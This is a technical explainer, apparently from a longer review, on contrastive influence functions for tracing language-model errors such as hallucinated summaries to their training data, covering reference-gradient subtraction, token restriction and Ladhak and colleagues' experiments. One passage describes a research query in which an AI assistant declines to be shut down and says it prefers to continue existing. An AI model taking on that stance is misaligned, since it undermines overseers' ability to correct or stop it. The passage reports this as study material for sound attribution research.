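# Contrastive influence functions: tracing specific model errors to training data

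## Influence functions, reference gradients and token restriction

Training data attribution means estimating which training examples are responsible for a given output or behaviour of a machine learning model. A standard tool is the influence function, which uses gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate how the probability of an output would change if one training example carried slightly more weight. Contrastive influence functions adapt this tool to search for the source of a specific error. They estimate each training example's influence on the wrong output and on a comparison output, such as the corrected answer, then rank the examples by the difference.

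Suppose a language model summarises a news story about a boat that washed up on a beach in Wales, and the summary puts the beach in Scotland. The likely culprits are training articles about Wales whose reference summaries say Scotland. *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto, 2022) planted swaps of this kind in a training set, the boat story included, to test the first contrastive attribution method for text generation. But the training data also contain many correctly summarised stories about boats, beaches and Wales, and those too made the model more likely to write a sentence like this one. Attribution helps here only if it ranks the Wales-to-Scotland swaps above these harmless stories, which plain influence functions often fail to do. The literature describes two corrections: subtracting the gradient of a reference output, and restricting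 the gradients or scores to particular tokens.

### The influence formula

Call the output whose origin is in question the query, $q$, and call a training example $z$. The influence of $z$ on $q$ is

$$I(z,q) = g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z .$$

The training gradient $g_z$ is the gradient of $\log p(z)$ with respect to the model's parameters. It points in the direction that raises the probability of $z$ fastest, which is roughly the direction in which training on $z$ moves the parameters. The query gradient $g_q$ is the gradient of $\log p(q)$, the log-probability of the query's output given its prompt. If the two gradients point the same way, a small step that makes $z$ more likely also makes $q$ more likely, and their product is positive.

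The inverse of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, sits between the two gradients. $H$ measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises as the parameters move in each direction. Its inverse shrinks a parameter change along steep directions, where the loss on other training examples would rise quickly, and enlarges one along flat directions. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points.

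Koh and Liang brought the formula into deep learning from robust statistics. Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. If we add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to the loss on $z$ and minimise again, the minimum moves by $\epsilon H^{-1} g_z$ to first order, and by the chain rule $\log p(q)$ changes by $\epsilon\, g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$. Adding another copy of $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/n$, and deleting $z$ to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the formula predicts the effect of deleting any single example without retraining. Koh and Liang checked this on a logistic regression model that classified handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a test image, deleted them one at a time, and retrained after each deletion. The actual changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones.

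Sign conventions for influence scores differ between papers. Here a positive score always means that the training example raises the probability of the query. Koh and Liang's score measures the change in the *loss* on the test point, so a positive score marks a harmful example. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of an example's absence, which reverses Koh and Liang's sign and matches the convention used here. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) also matches it, because a positive score there means that the model's confidence would drop without the example. Other papers put a minus sign in front of the formula and use log-probability for the query but loss for the training example. The two negatives cancel, so these scores match too. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025)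 starts from this last form but drops the minus sign when it defines its contrastive score. Read literally, that score would be highest for documents that make toxic text *less* likely. This is presumably a notation error, since penalising the highest-scoring tokens reduces toxicity in the paper, but anyone reimplementing the formula should check the sign first.

### From the formula to a language model

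For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries, too many to store or invert. The derivation also assumes that training reached a unique minimum, which practically never happens with neural networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) addresses both problems. It replaces $H$ with a related matrix, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, and adds a small constant to the diagonal so that an inverse always exists. The score then estimates a more local effect, which is what would change if the model fitted $z$ a little better while its outputs and parameters stayed close to their current values. Researchers disagree about whether this estimate is a useful guide to actual retraining. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of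 the settings it tested.

To make the inverse cheap, Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC adds a correction to the eigenvalues of the result. One fit per model is enough for any number of queries. (Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the correction and kept to K-FAC.)

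Other methods change more than the approximation. Plain gradient similarity sets the Hessian to the identity matrix and compares the two gradients directly, as a dot product or a cosine. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which also has no curvature term. It takes the dot product at several saved checkpoints of the training run, weights each by the learning rate, and adds them up. The checkpoints are only a sample of the run, which may reduce accuracy, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) presents TrackStar, which compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, corrects it with an approximate curvature matrix and scales it to length one, so that the score is a cosine.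 The compression makes it possible to store a gradient for every training document and reuse it for later queries. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar with an 8-billion-parameter model to search a corpus of 160 billion tokens.

Curvature seems to matter. On an 810-million-parameter language model, Grosse and colleagues compared estimates from EK-FAC and the plain dot product with a direct optimisation of the local question described above, and EK-FAC agreed with it better. EK-FAC's top results also had clear word overlap with the query, while the dot product's had no noticeable relation to it.

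Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models studied this way before were vision models with 300 million. The method still requires a training gradient for each candidate document, so searching the whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining itself. They therefore scanned at least 10 million sequences and shared each training gradient among dozens of queries. On their scale, a score of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence raises the log-probability of the whole answer by 1. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a single sequence above 1. The answers apparently depended on many documents together. Someone tracing an error is therefore usually looking for a type of example, of which there may be hundreds, and only rarely for a single responsible document.

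### Why shared topic outranks the error

The log-probability of a summary is a sum over its tokens (words and word fragments), so the query gradient is a sum too. In the boat summary, one token contains the error. The others cover the boat, the beach, the family that found it, the syntax of a news summary, and function words such as "a" and "on". A training document from which the model learned any of that has a positive product with most of the terms in the sum, whereas a document that contains the Wales-to-Scotland swap in a story about rugby has a positive product with just one or two.

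The highest-ranked training sequences support this. Grosse and colleagues used a query in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing. For their 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings of tokens with the query but were at best vaguely related to its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America, and another was about an Israeli coalition government with no right to "continue existing". The 52-billion-parameter model did much better, and its top sequences shared the theme of survival but few of the words. However, sequences that share a query's theme don't necessarily share its error, and a larger model may simply replace overlap in wording with overlap in subject.

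Format can dominate in the same way. Chang and colleagues queried their model for facts using fixed templates, such as a college's name followed by "is located in the following country", and found that the top results largely resembled the template even after curvature correction. In Coalson and colleagues' toxicity study, high-influence documents often contained common tokens unrelated to toxicity, such as punctuation and "the". Sindlinger and colleagues point out more generally that when a query has some property, a high score may come from another feature that occurs alongside it.

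### Subtracting a reference

The remedy is to choose a second output, the reference, which resembles the query in everything except the error. For the boat story it would be the same summary with Wales in place of Scotland. Write $r$ for the reference and $g_r$ for its gradient. Contrastive influence is the influence on the query minus the influence on the reference, and because the formula is linear in the query gradient, the subtraction can happen before any training example comes into play:

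$$I(z,q) - I(z,r) = g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z - g_r^\top H^{-1} g_z = (g_q - g_r)^\top H^{-1} g_z .$$

Subtracting two influence scores gives the same result as computing one score from the difference between their gradients, $g_q - g_r$. This difference is the gradient of $\log p(q) - \log p(r)$, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A contrastive score therefore estimates how much a training example shifts the model towards the wrong answer *relative to* the right one, and an example that raises both log-probabilities equally scores zero. The identity also holds for averages, and Coalson and colleagues use it to subtract the mean gradient of a set of harmless texts from the mean gradient of a set of toxic ones. The contrast adds almost no computation because the long pass over the training data is unchanged and the only extra work is computing the reference gradient.

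A model with two parameters illustrates the effect. The first parameter represents the topic, the second represents the choice between the wrong and the right place name, and the Hessian is the identity. The wrong answer has gradient $(10, 1)$ and the corrected answer has gradient $(10, -1)$. The first components match because the two texts are nearly the same, and only the second components differ. Training example A shares only the topic and has gradient $(3, 0)$. Example B contains the error and has gradient $(0.5, 2)$.

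| Training example | Gradient | Influence on wrong answer | Influence on corrected answer | Contrastive influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (on topic only) | (3, 0) | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| B (contains the error) | (0.5, 2) | 7 | 3 | 4 |

A's plain score is more than four times B's. After subtraction, the gradient is $(10,1) - (10,-1) = (0, 2)$. Its dot products with A and B are 0 and 4, so B now ranks first.

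Scaling all gradients to length one, as TrackStar does, prevents a document from ranking high merely because its gradient is long. It does not help here, because the cosine with the wrong answer is 0.995 for A and 0.34 for B. A realistic Hessian could help. If the curvature along the topic direction were 100 instead of 1, because a large part of the training data depends on it, the plain scores would be 0.3 for A and 2.05 for B, and no reference would be necessary. Chang and colleagues use roughly this approach for their template problem. They mix into the curvature matrix an estimate from the evaluation queries, tuned to damp about the 1,000 strongest gradient components that the queries have in common. This suppresses what is common across a whole set of queries, whereas a reference removes what one particular wrong answer shares with one particular right answer, which is closer to what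 one wants for a single error.

Subtracting the reference gradient can fail to remove the topic if the two gradients differ in length. Suppose the corrected answer had the gradient $(20, -2)$, which has the same direction as before but twice the length, as might happen if the reference text were much longer than the query. The subtracted gradient is then $(-10, 3)$. B scores 1 and A scores −30, so being on topic now lowers a document's score. Scaling both gradients to length one before subtracting avoids this, and in this example returns A's score to zero. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract normalised scores, so their contrast is not quite the quantity in the equation above, and the two versions can rank documents differently whenever the query and reference gradients differ in length.

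### Restricting the tokens

The loss of a document is a sum over its tokens, and so is its log-probability:

$$\log p(z) = \sum_t \log p(z_t \mid z_{<t}), \qquad I(z,q) = \sum_t g_q^\top H^{-1} g_{z,t},$$

where $z_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$ and $g_{z,t}$ is the gradient of the $t$-th term alone. Each term of the second sum is a token-wise score, the part of a document's influence that comes from the loss on one of its tokens. With $g_q - g_r$ in place of $g_q$ the same split gives token-wise contrastive scores.

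Suppose the gradient of example B, $(0.5, 2)$, is the sum of $(0.1, 2.4)$ from the token "Scotland" and $(0.4, -0.4)$ from all the other tokens. In the plain score of 7, "Scotland" accounts for 3.4 and the other tokens for 3.6. In the contrastive score of 4, "Scotland" accounts for 4.8 and the other tokens for −0.8. The contrast shifts the weight to the token responsible for the error, but the other tokens still lower the total, and in a document of a thousand tokens their contribution can outweigh that of the responsible token. Some authors average over tokens instead of adding, which also divides the contribution of a lone strong token by the length of its document.

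Token restriction can apply to either side of the product, with different effects. On the query side, it changes what is measured. Grosse and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both take the gradient of the model's answer only, not the prompt. A narrower restriction measures only the probability of "Scotland", given the summary up to that point. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test attribution on queries with single-token answers. They get better results when they replace log-probability with log-odds, the logarithm of the token's probability divided by the total probability of all other tokens. A query-side restriction changes only one vector, $g_q$, which is then used to score every training document.

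Token restriction overlaps in part with what a reference does. The wrong and the corrected summary are identical up to the place name, so their log-probability terms up to that point cancel exactly in the subtraction. The terms for the words after it, about the school in America that launched the boat, cancel only roughly, since the model predicts them from two different contexts. Restricting the query to the place name removes those terms as well. But restriction by itself cannot remove the part of the gradient of "Scotland" that would make *any* British place name more likely at this point in the sentence. Removing that part requires subtracting the gradient of "Wales", and the two methods can be used together.

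Restriction on the document side keeps only some of the token-wise scores in the training text. Yu and colleagues average only the highest token scores in each document. Coalson and colleagues select individual training tokens so that they can penalise the model for predicting them. Selecting the top-scoring tokens is not linear, unlike restricting the query, because the tokens that score highest for the wrong answer need not be those that score highest for the corrected one. Subtracting two top-token totals is therefore not the same as adding up the top contrastive scores, and the natural order is to subtract first and then select the top tokens.

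When a training summary follows an article about Wales, the loss on "Scotland" and its gradient depend on all the preceding text, including the article. A token-wise score therefore doesn't measure the effect of deleting the word. This dependence is partly useful for error tracing, because "Scotland" is an error only given the article. Grosse and colleagues, and later Yu and colleagues, also split the gradient, but slightly differently, by the position at which the parameter update arises rather than by the token whose loss produces it. A position's share then depends on later tokens too, because gradients flow back to it from later predictions. This split also moves the highlighting one token earlier, so when the prediction of "George" in "President George Washington" is what matters, the highlighted word is "President".

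Grosse and colleagues could learn little from whether an individual token's score was positive or negative. They also found that sequences whose influence was concentrated on a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query. They marked the most extreme ones as spurious, though they couldn't tell whether the cause was an error in the algorithm or a real pattern. This is a concern for document-side restriction, which looks for such concentrated scores.

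### Measuring a ranking

All these methods produce a ranked list of training examples, and most of the evidence for them comes from checking how many of the right examples rank near the top. Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked examples that have the property being sought. If 30 of the top 100 documents contain the error, precision at 100 is 0.30. When a query has exactly $N$ true source documents, recall at $N$ is the share of them that appear in the top $N$. With 50 true sources and 20 of them in the top 50, recall at $N$ is 0.40. (Chang and colleagues use "recall@10" to mean the share of queries with at least one supporting passage in the top ten.) The area under the precision-recall curve, auPR, needs no fixed cut-off because the curve covers precision and recall at every depth of the list. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives about the share of true sources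 in the data, so an auPR of 0.2 is poor if a fifth of the documents are sources and very good if one in a thousand is.

The number of candidates affects the other measures just as much. Chang and colleagues reran an earlier gradient method, TRAK, on a fact-tracing task and scored it by mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct hit. TRAK scored 0.401 against 300 distractor sentences per query, but 0.001 against all 19.6 million sentences in the collection.

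The usual baseline is BM25, a text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In the variant that Grosse and colleagues use to pre-filter documents, a word that occurs in $n$ of $C$ documents has the weight $\log\left(\frac{C-n+0.5}{n+0.5}+1\right)$. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.7, and a word found in a hundred of them has a weight of 9.2. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it can't measure what the model learned from a document, but it is still hard to beat. Ladhak and colleagues found that gradient-based methods did worse than BM25 at finding planted errors, and in the tests of Yu and colleagues, BM25 still performed well when the performance of most gradient methods collapsed.

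This is partly because these measures reward finding text that *contains* the property, which a search engine is good at. Chang and colleagues tested influence separately by training the finished model on each retrieved passage for a single step and measuring how much the probability of the answer rose. TrackStar's passages raised it more than BM25's did, although BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact.

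## Tracing hallucinated summaries with corrected outputs

A word search finds planted errors well only if the faulty training texts are worded differently from the correct ones. It works poorly when the training set holds about one correct story about Wales for every corrupted one, because both match a faulty summary about Wales. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto created this situation to test their method, Contrastive Error Attribution. They wanted to clean the data by finding the training examples behind an error, deleting them, and retraining a model that no longer makes that error.

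Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto described the method in a 2022 preprint, *Tracing and Removing Data Errors in Natural Language Generation Datasets*. They published a revised version under the newer title in July 2023, with somewhat different figures and an additional dataset. The experiments use BART, a fairly small pretrained model that takes one text as input and generates another.

### The score and the choice of reference

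The query is the model's faulty summary, and the reference is a corrected version of it. A training example's score is the difference between its influences on the two, as defined above. Earlier work on error tracing used one of these influences at a time, with some researchers looking for examples that make the correct output less likely and others for examples that make the wrong output more likely.

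For a classifier with two labels, either half is enough. Let $q$ be the wrong label and $r$ the right one. Since $p(r) = 1 - p(q)$, an example that raises one probability must lower the other, and the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions:

$$g_r = -\frac{p(q)}{p(r)}\, g_q, \qquad g_q - g_r = \frac{1}{p(r)}\, g_q .$$

The subtraction multiplies every training example's score by the same positive number, so the ranking stays the same. Ladhak and colleagues suggest that this is why hardly anyone had studied contrastive scores before, as most work on influence concerned classification. But a summariser spreads its probability over many possible sentences. A correct story about a boat in Wales can make both the Scottish and the Welsh summary more likely, and summaries about rugby or inflation less likely. The two gradients then point in nearly the same direction, and subtracting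 one from the other changes the ranking greatly.

Ladhak and colleagues correct a hallucinated summary by editing the model's output as little as possible. A model trained on *New York Times* abstracts began one summary with "Michael Mewshaw travel article on Naples, Italy", although the article never mentions Mewshaw. The corrected version removes only his name. A summary written from scratch would also differ in style, length and choice of detail, and the contrast would then pick up training examples related to those differences. The summaries supplied with this dataset are unsuitable as corrections because they often have the same fault. Correcting the planted place names doesn't require a human editor, since the original names can be restored.

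### Loss differences between two copies of the model

Ladhak and colleagues don't compute this score from gradients of the training examples. They make two copies of the model and train one for a few steps on the faulty outputs and the other for the same number of steps on the corrections. Then they measure the loss of every training example $z$ under both copies:

$$C(z) = \ell(z;\theta_{\text{corrected}}) - \ell(z;\theta_{\text{faulty}}).$$

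An example scores high if the copy that learned the corrections predicts it less well than the copy that learned the errors. A rugby report whose summary wrongly places a Welsh match in Scotland should score higher than a correct report of the same match, which should score low.

An influence function estimates a training example's effect on an output. Here the model trains on outputs instead, and the effect is measured on the training examples. For small changes, both directions give the same number because the curvature matrix is symmetric. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested this equivalence in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* with actual training runs on three image datasets. With logistic regression, they compared the effect of deleting a training image on a test image's loss with the effect of adding the test image on the training image's loss. The correlations were between 0.97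 and 1.00. With a convolutional network, random variation between runs hides the effect of a single image, so they compared 30 groups of images with different shares of wrong labels. The correlations were between 0.86 and 0.98, but this test is easier because a group full of wrong labels should stand out in both directions.

To first order, the loss difference is a gradient product. The loss is the negative log-probability, so the gradient of the loss on $z$ is $-g_z$, and the minus sign reverses the order of the two copies:

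$$C(z) \approx -g_z^\top(\theta_{\text{corrected}} - \theta_{\text{faulty}}) = g_z^\top(\theta_{\text{faulty}} - \theta_{\text{corrected}}) \approx c\, (g_q - g_r)^\top g_z ,$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. This is the contrastive score with the Hessian set to the identity, provided that the copies train by plain gradient descent. Other optimisers imply other scores. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, show that a single step of plain gradient descent corresponds to the dot product, a step of the Adam optimiser to a cosine, and a step of Newton's method to the full formula with the Hessian.

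Isonuma and Titov use the reversed direction to score whole training datasets. They use gradient ascent on the loss to make a model *unlearn* a set of test outputs, then measure which training datasets it predicts worse. In a test with synthetic tasks, this score separated two datasets with a related task from two with an unrelated one about as well as retraining did, whether or not the answer format matched. However, their method uses no reference and compares the unlearned model with the original.

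Loss differences require only forward passes on the training examples, which saves time and memory. In Ko and colleagues' measurements on a vision model, computing gradients took up to 11 times as much time and five times as much memory as a forward pass. But each new type of error requires two new copies of the model and another pass through the training data with each, whereas stored training gradients can be reused for any number of queries.

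Taking several steps also moves the copies beyond the range where the linear approximation holds, and this seems to help. In the preprint's test with England changed to China, one step gave an auPR of 54.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Five steps gave 90.2, ten gave 95.1 and twenty gave 91.2. The learning rate matters as much. At five steps, the best rate tried gave 92.1, but a rate 50 times smaller gave 56.4 and a rate twice as large gave 59.1. Ladhak and colleagues could measure these differences because they had planted the errors themselves, but someone tracing a natural error has no labels to tune against. Isonuma and Titov also found their reversed method relatively sensitive to the number of steps and the learning rate.

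The choice of starting point for the two copies also raises a question about what the score measures. The best was BART before any fine-tuning on summaries, which gave 90.2, while the checkpoints saved after each of the ten training epochs gave between 81 and 86. BART had not seen the planted examples at that point, so the score can't measure what it learned from them. It must instead reflect whether a training example resembles the faulty outputs more than the corrected ones, according to a model that has just been trained on a few of each. That works well for cleaning a dataset, but it makes the method look more like a sensitive similarity search than an estimate of influence. The retraining tests have to establish whether the examples it finds cause the errors.

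### A classifier trained on the extremes

Scores for individual examples are noisy. Ladhak and colleagues' ranking was very precise at the top but tended to deteriorate when they tried to recover more than half of the errors of a given kind. They therefore treated the 500 highest-scored training examples as errors and the 500 lowest-scored as clean, and fine-tuned Electra, another pretrained language model, to tell them apart. They then used this classifier to score the whole training set.

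The choice of negatives probably matters. The lowest-scoring examples are those that the corrected copy predicts much better than the faulty copy, and in the planted test many of these are presumably correct stories about the same place. If so, the classifier learns to distinguish the errors from close counterparts, which teaches it more than random articles would.

The classifier uses text and no gradients, so it learns what this kind of error looks like. It can find errors that the original score missed if they follow a common pattern, such as a place name in the summary that contradicts the article. It would not help with a mistake that occurs in only one training example, and any sound examples in the top 500 would train it on the wrong pattern.

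### Planted entity swaps

For the main test, Ladhak and colleagues used XSum, a collection of about 200,000 news articles with one-sentence summaries. They paired four common place names with unrelated ones. When a common name appeared in both an article and its summary, they replaced it in the summary with the unrelated one, with a probability of one half. After training BART-base on the altered data for ten epochs, they collected five of its faulty summaries for each swap and used them to search for the planted examples. The table gives the preprint's auPR for each swap, in percent.

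| Swap | Planted examples | Share of training set | BM25 | TracIn | Contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England to China | 2,383 | 1.17% | 31.65 | 5.70 | 98.23 |
| Wales to Scotland | 1,881 | 0.92% | 7.70 | 2.66 | 92.53 |
| Australia to France | 722 | 0.35% | 9.60 | 2.44 | 76.90 |
| London to Belfast | 1,234 | 0.61% | 2.70 | 2.05 | 95.86 |

The contrastive method's mean average precision over the four swaps was 90.88 in the preprint of Ladhak and colleagues and 93.15 in the published version. BM25 scored 12.91 and TracIn 3.21. BARTScore, a baseline that compares texts through a model's internal representations, scored 3.91, and a random ranking scored 0.77. TracIn did better than chance, but not well enough to be used for cleaning a dataset.

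Australia to France was the hardest swap and also the rarest. Without the classifier, increasing the number of faulty summaries from five to fifteen raised the auPR for this swap from 60.7 to 83.3, and using twenty did not raise it further. Fifteen corrected outputs is still a small number compared with the hundreds of training examples they help find.

However, the experiment's design favours the contrastive method. Every planted error of one type replaces the same name with the same other name, and the reference differs from the query in exactly that substitution. Natural errors are rarely so uniform, and Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that their swaps may not be realistic.

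### How much the contrast explains

The method combines the contrast, loss differences and a classifier. The published version includes tests on the London to Belfast swap with some of these parts removed. The full method scores 96.40, compared with 86.47 without the classifier and 17.72 without the contrast. TracIn scores 86.83 when the contrast and classifier are added to it.

The version that scores 17.72 almost certainly no longer has the classifier, which affects how to read the score. The preprint has the same set of rows for England to China, with scores of 98.23, 90.24 and 6.75. The last score matches the best result without the contrast in a separate comparison of checkpoints, which was run entirely without the classifier. The preprint also describes the result as the effect of gradient steps alone, after both other parts were removed. The rows are therefore cumulative, and the parts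 can be put back one at a time.

| Version | London to Belfast (published version) | England to China (preprint) |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 2.05 | 5.70 |
| Loss differences only | 17.72 | 6.75 |
| Loss differences and contrast | 86.47 | 90.24 |
| Loss differences, contrast and classifier | 96.40 | 98.23 |
| TracIn, contrast and classifier | 86.83 | 94.51 |

(The TracIn value for London to Belfast comes from the preprint, but the average for TracIn is identical in both versions.)

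On this reading, the contrast accounts for 69 of the 94 points (73%) that separate TracIn from the full method on London to Belfast, and 83 of 93 points (90%) on England to China. The loss differences contribute 17% and 1% respectively, and the classifier contributes about a tenth in both cases.

These shares depend on the order in which the parts are added. With the contrast and the classifier already in place, replacing TracIn's gradient products with loss differences adds 10 points on one swap and 4 on the other. There are no results for TracIn with only the contrast, or for the classifier without the contrast. Without the contrast, the classifier would probably learn to recognise the topic, because it would be trained on the top 500 of a mostly wrong ranking.

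The comparison at least doesn't disadvantage the version without contrast, because Ladhak and colleagues started it from the checkpoint that worked best for it. With the full method's starting checkpoint, it scored 1.38 on England to China, barely above the 1.15 of a random ranking.

### Deleting the examples and retraining

The first natural dataset was a set of *New York Times* articles with short abstracts. Ladhak and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if it named a person and no part of the name appeared in the article. They detected names with spaCy, a standard text-processing library. BART-large trained on the full dataset produced hallucinated summaries 18.05% of the time. They edited the hallucinated names out of 20 of these summaries, ranked the training set, deleted the top-ranked examples and fine-tuned a new model on the rest. They used an oracle as an approximate upper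 bound, which deletes every training example in which spaCy finds a hallucinated name.

| Method | Hallucination rate after deleting 20,000 | After deleting 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 17.16% | 17.86% |
| BM25 | 16.04% | 14.81% |
| BARTScore | 15.00% | 14.27% |
| Contrastive method | 11.90% | 5.24% |
| Oracle (23,000 deleted) | 7.14% | |

The preprint reported 10.50% and 7.62% for the contrastive method. The values changed by a couple of points between versions, but the method beat the baselines in both. Deleting 50,000 examples chosen by TracIn made almost no difference, so the contrastive method's improvement comes from which examples are removed, not just from a smaller training set.

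However, the deletions are imprecise. About 18% of the training examples contain names that spaCy flags, and the oracle deletes 23,000 examples, which implies a training set of around 130,000. Deleting 50,000 therefore removes more than a third of the training set, including at least 27,000 examples with no flagged name. The method's ranking reached an auPR of 44.7 on this dataset, well above the 22.0 for the best baseline and 17.8 for a random order, but far below the 93 in the planted test.

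Some of the apparent false alarms were correct. The method retrieved summaries that credit the critics Joanne Starkey and Jon Pareles, whom the articles don't name, and spaCy failed to recognise either as a person. This may partly explain why the method could beat the oracle.

The cleaned model also scores somewhat lower on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the dataset's own summaries, partly because the test counts even a correct name as a hallucination if the article doesn't contain it. In one example, the dataset's summary begins by naming the columnist George Vecsey, whose name isn't in the article. The original model guessed his name correctly, while the cleaned model wrote "Article discusses", which is faithful to the article but shares fewer words with the dataset's summary. In another example, a theatre review by Peter Marks, the original model credited Ben Brantley and the oracle's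 model credited Stephen Holden, while the cleaned model just called it a review. The cleaned model had apparently stopped supplying bylines. According to Ladhak and colleagues, the quality of the summaries did not visibly decline even after 50,000 deletions.

The classifier matters more here than in the planted test because the task is to find tens of thousands of examples. In the preprint, the hallucination rate after 20,000 deletions was 10.50% with the classifier and 14.65% without it. After 50,000 deletions, the rates were closer, at 7.62% and 8.98%.

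The published version adds E2E, a dataset in which the model writes restaurant descriptions from a list of facts. Handwritten rules detect semantic errors. Cleaning with the contrastive method reduced the paper's measure of semantic errors from 6.08 to 2.76, while TracIn reduced it to 5.08 and the oracle to 1.43. The methods were much closer in how well they ranked the training examples, with an auPR of 71.6 for the contrastive method and 65.8 for TracIn. A random order already scores 50.5 because about half of the examples trigger the rules.

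The approach assumes that errors come from faulty training data. For these two datasets the assumption is mostly right, since the oracle's deletions removed 60% of the hallucinations and 76% of the semantic errors. Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty examples that the automatic checks missed, and some may have nothing to do with bad data. The method can't distinguish these cases. It ranks the training examples for any pair of wrong and right outputs, and the classifier receives its 500 supposed errors whether or not any training example caused the mistake. Only retraining can determine this, and it was practical here because the models were small. All the training and evaluation took roughly 200 hours on a machine with four A100 processors.

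Another limit is that the method needs corrected outputs. Deleting a stray name takes seconds, but correcting a subtle mistake in a long technical answer requires someone who knows the right answer, and there may be no obvious minimal edit. Ladhak and colleagues also worked only with fine-tuning data, where the errors and the task are closely related. Sindlinger and colleagues later applied the same score to pretraining data.

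### Two copies without a corrected output

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, DABGO, which also compares two updated copies of a model but doesn't use a corrected output. It starts from a single text $q$ that the model generated. One copy takes ten steps of gradient descent on the loss of $q$, which makes the text more likely, and the other takes ten steps of gradient ascent, which makes it less likely. A diagonal approximation of the curvature matrix scales the steps to limit what else the copies forget. The score of a training example is the *absolute* difference between its losses under the two copies.

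DABGO resembles the loss-difference method in form but measures something else. Ladhak and colleagues' copies differ in the direction $g_q - g_r$, where the subtraction has removed most of the shared topic. DABGO's copies move forwards and backwards along the gradient of $q$ alone, so to first order their difference is twice the plain influence score. That score still reflects everything in $q$, including its topic and format.

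Using both directions improves the estimate. In a test on three retrieved passages per query, the combined method scored 101.2 on the measure described below, ascent alone 83.4 and descent alone 22.5. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that ascent and descent capture complementary signals. Another possible, simpler explanation is that when two copies of the model move equally far in opposite directions, the second-order terms of the loss change cancel in the subtraction, which leaves a cleaner estimate of the linear effect.

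The absolute value is a drawback for tracing errors because it gives the same score to a passage that supports the output and a passage that contradicts it. A document with the right fact could therefore rank as high as the document with the wrong one.

Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on two small models with the GPT-2 architecture, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. For their main measure, they adapted Chang and colleagues' test, in which the model takes one training step on the retrieved passages, and recorded the percentage change, up or down, in the probability of the generated text. On Wikipedia, with ten passages, DABGO scored 77.7 and BM25 scored 57.0, though BM25 scored higher when only the top passage was used (159.1 against 133.8). On the books, with twenty passages, DABGO scored 470.7, compared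 with 258.5 for Gecko, a search method based on text embeddings, and 104.4 for BM25. TrackStar scored close to random on both datasets, but Berdoz and colleagues ran it without the part of its curvature matrix that comes from the evaluation queries.

This measure suits DABGO because both identify pairs of texts in which training on one changes the probability of the other, regardless of the direction of the change. Retraining is a more independent check. For four texts generated by the book model, Berdoz and colleagues deleted the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages, between 0.1% and 0.6% of the training set, and trained a new model from scratch each time. The loss on the generated text was consistently higher after DABGO's deletions than after those of BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. Four texts and a tiny model are limited evidence, but the result suggests that the passages DABGO found had contributed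 to the output.

The test does not show whether DABGO can find the source of an *error*. This would matter for an example from Berdoz and colleagues, whose Wikipedia model wrote that Mount Everest is 8,948 metres high, about 100 metres too much. They do not think such errors prevent attribution, which is fair for the sentence as a whole, since passages about Everest and the Himalayas presumably did shape it. But finding the source of the wrong digit would require comparing the sentence with a copy that gives the height as 8,848 metres, and DABGO has no way to use that copy.

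## Testing the contrast on sentence pairs with known training data

Ladhak and colleagues knew which training examples were faulty because they had planted them in a fine-tuning set. Sindlinger and colleagues wanted the same certainty for pretraining, where a model learns from billions of words and nobody knows in advance which sentences taught it what. They got it by removing text instead of adding it. If a model trained without certain sentences lacks an ability it otherwise has, those sentences were probably the source, and a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

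### Removing a property from the corpus

The test starts with a property that a filter can recognise, such as the presence of a reflexive pronoun. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on the whole corpus and another only on the sentences without the property. Both models started from the same initial parameters but saw their data in different random orders.

Each test question is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the property under study, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher log-probability. Sindlinger and colleagues kept only the pairs that the full model passed and the filtered model failed. For each of these pairs, they ranked training sentences by their influence on the full model and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

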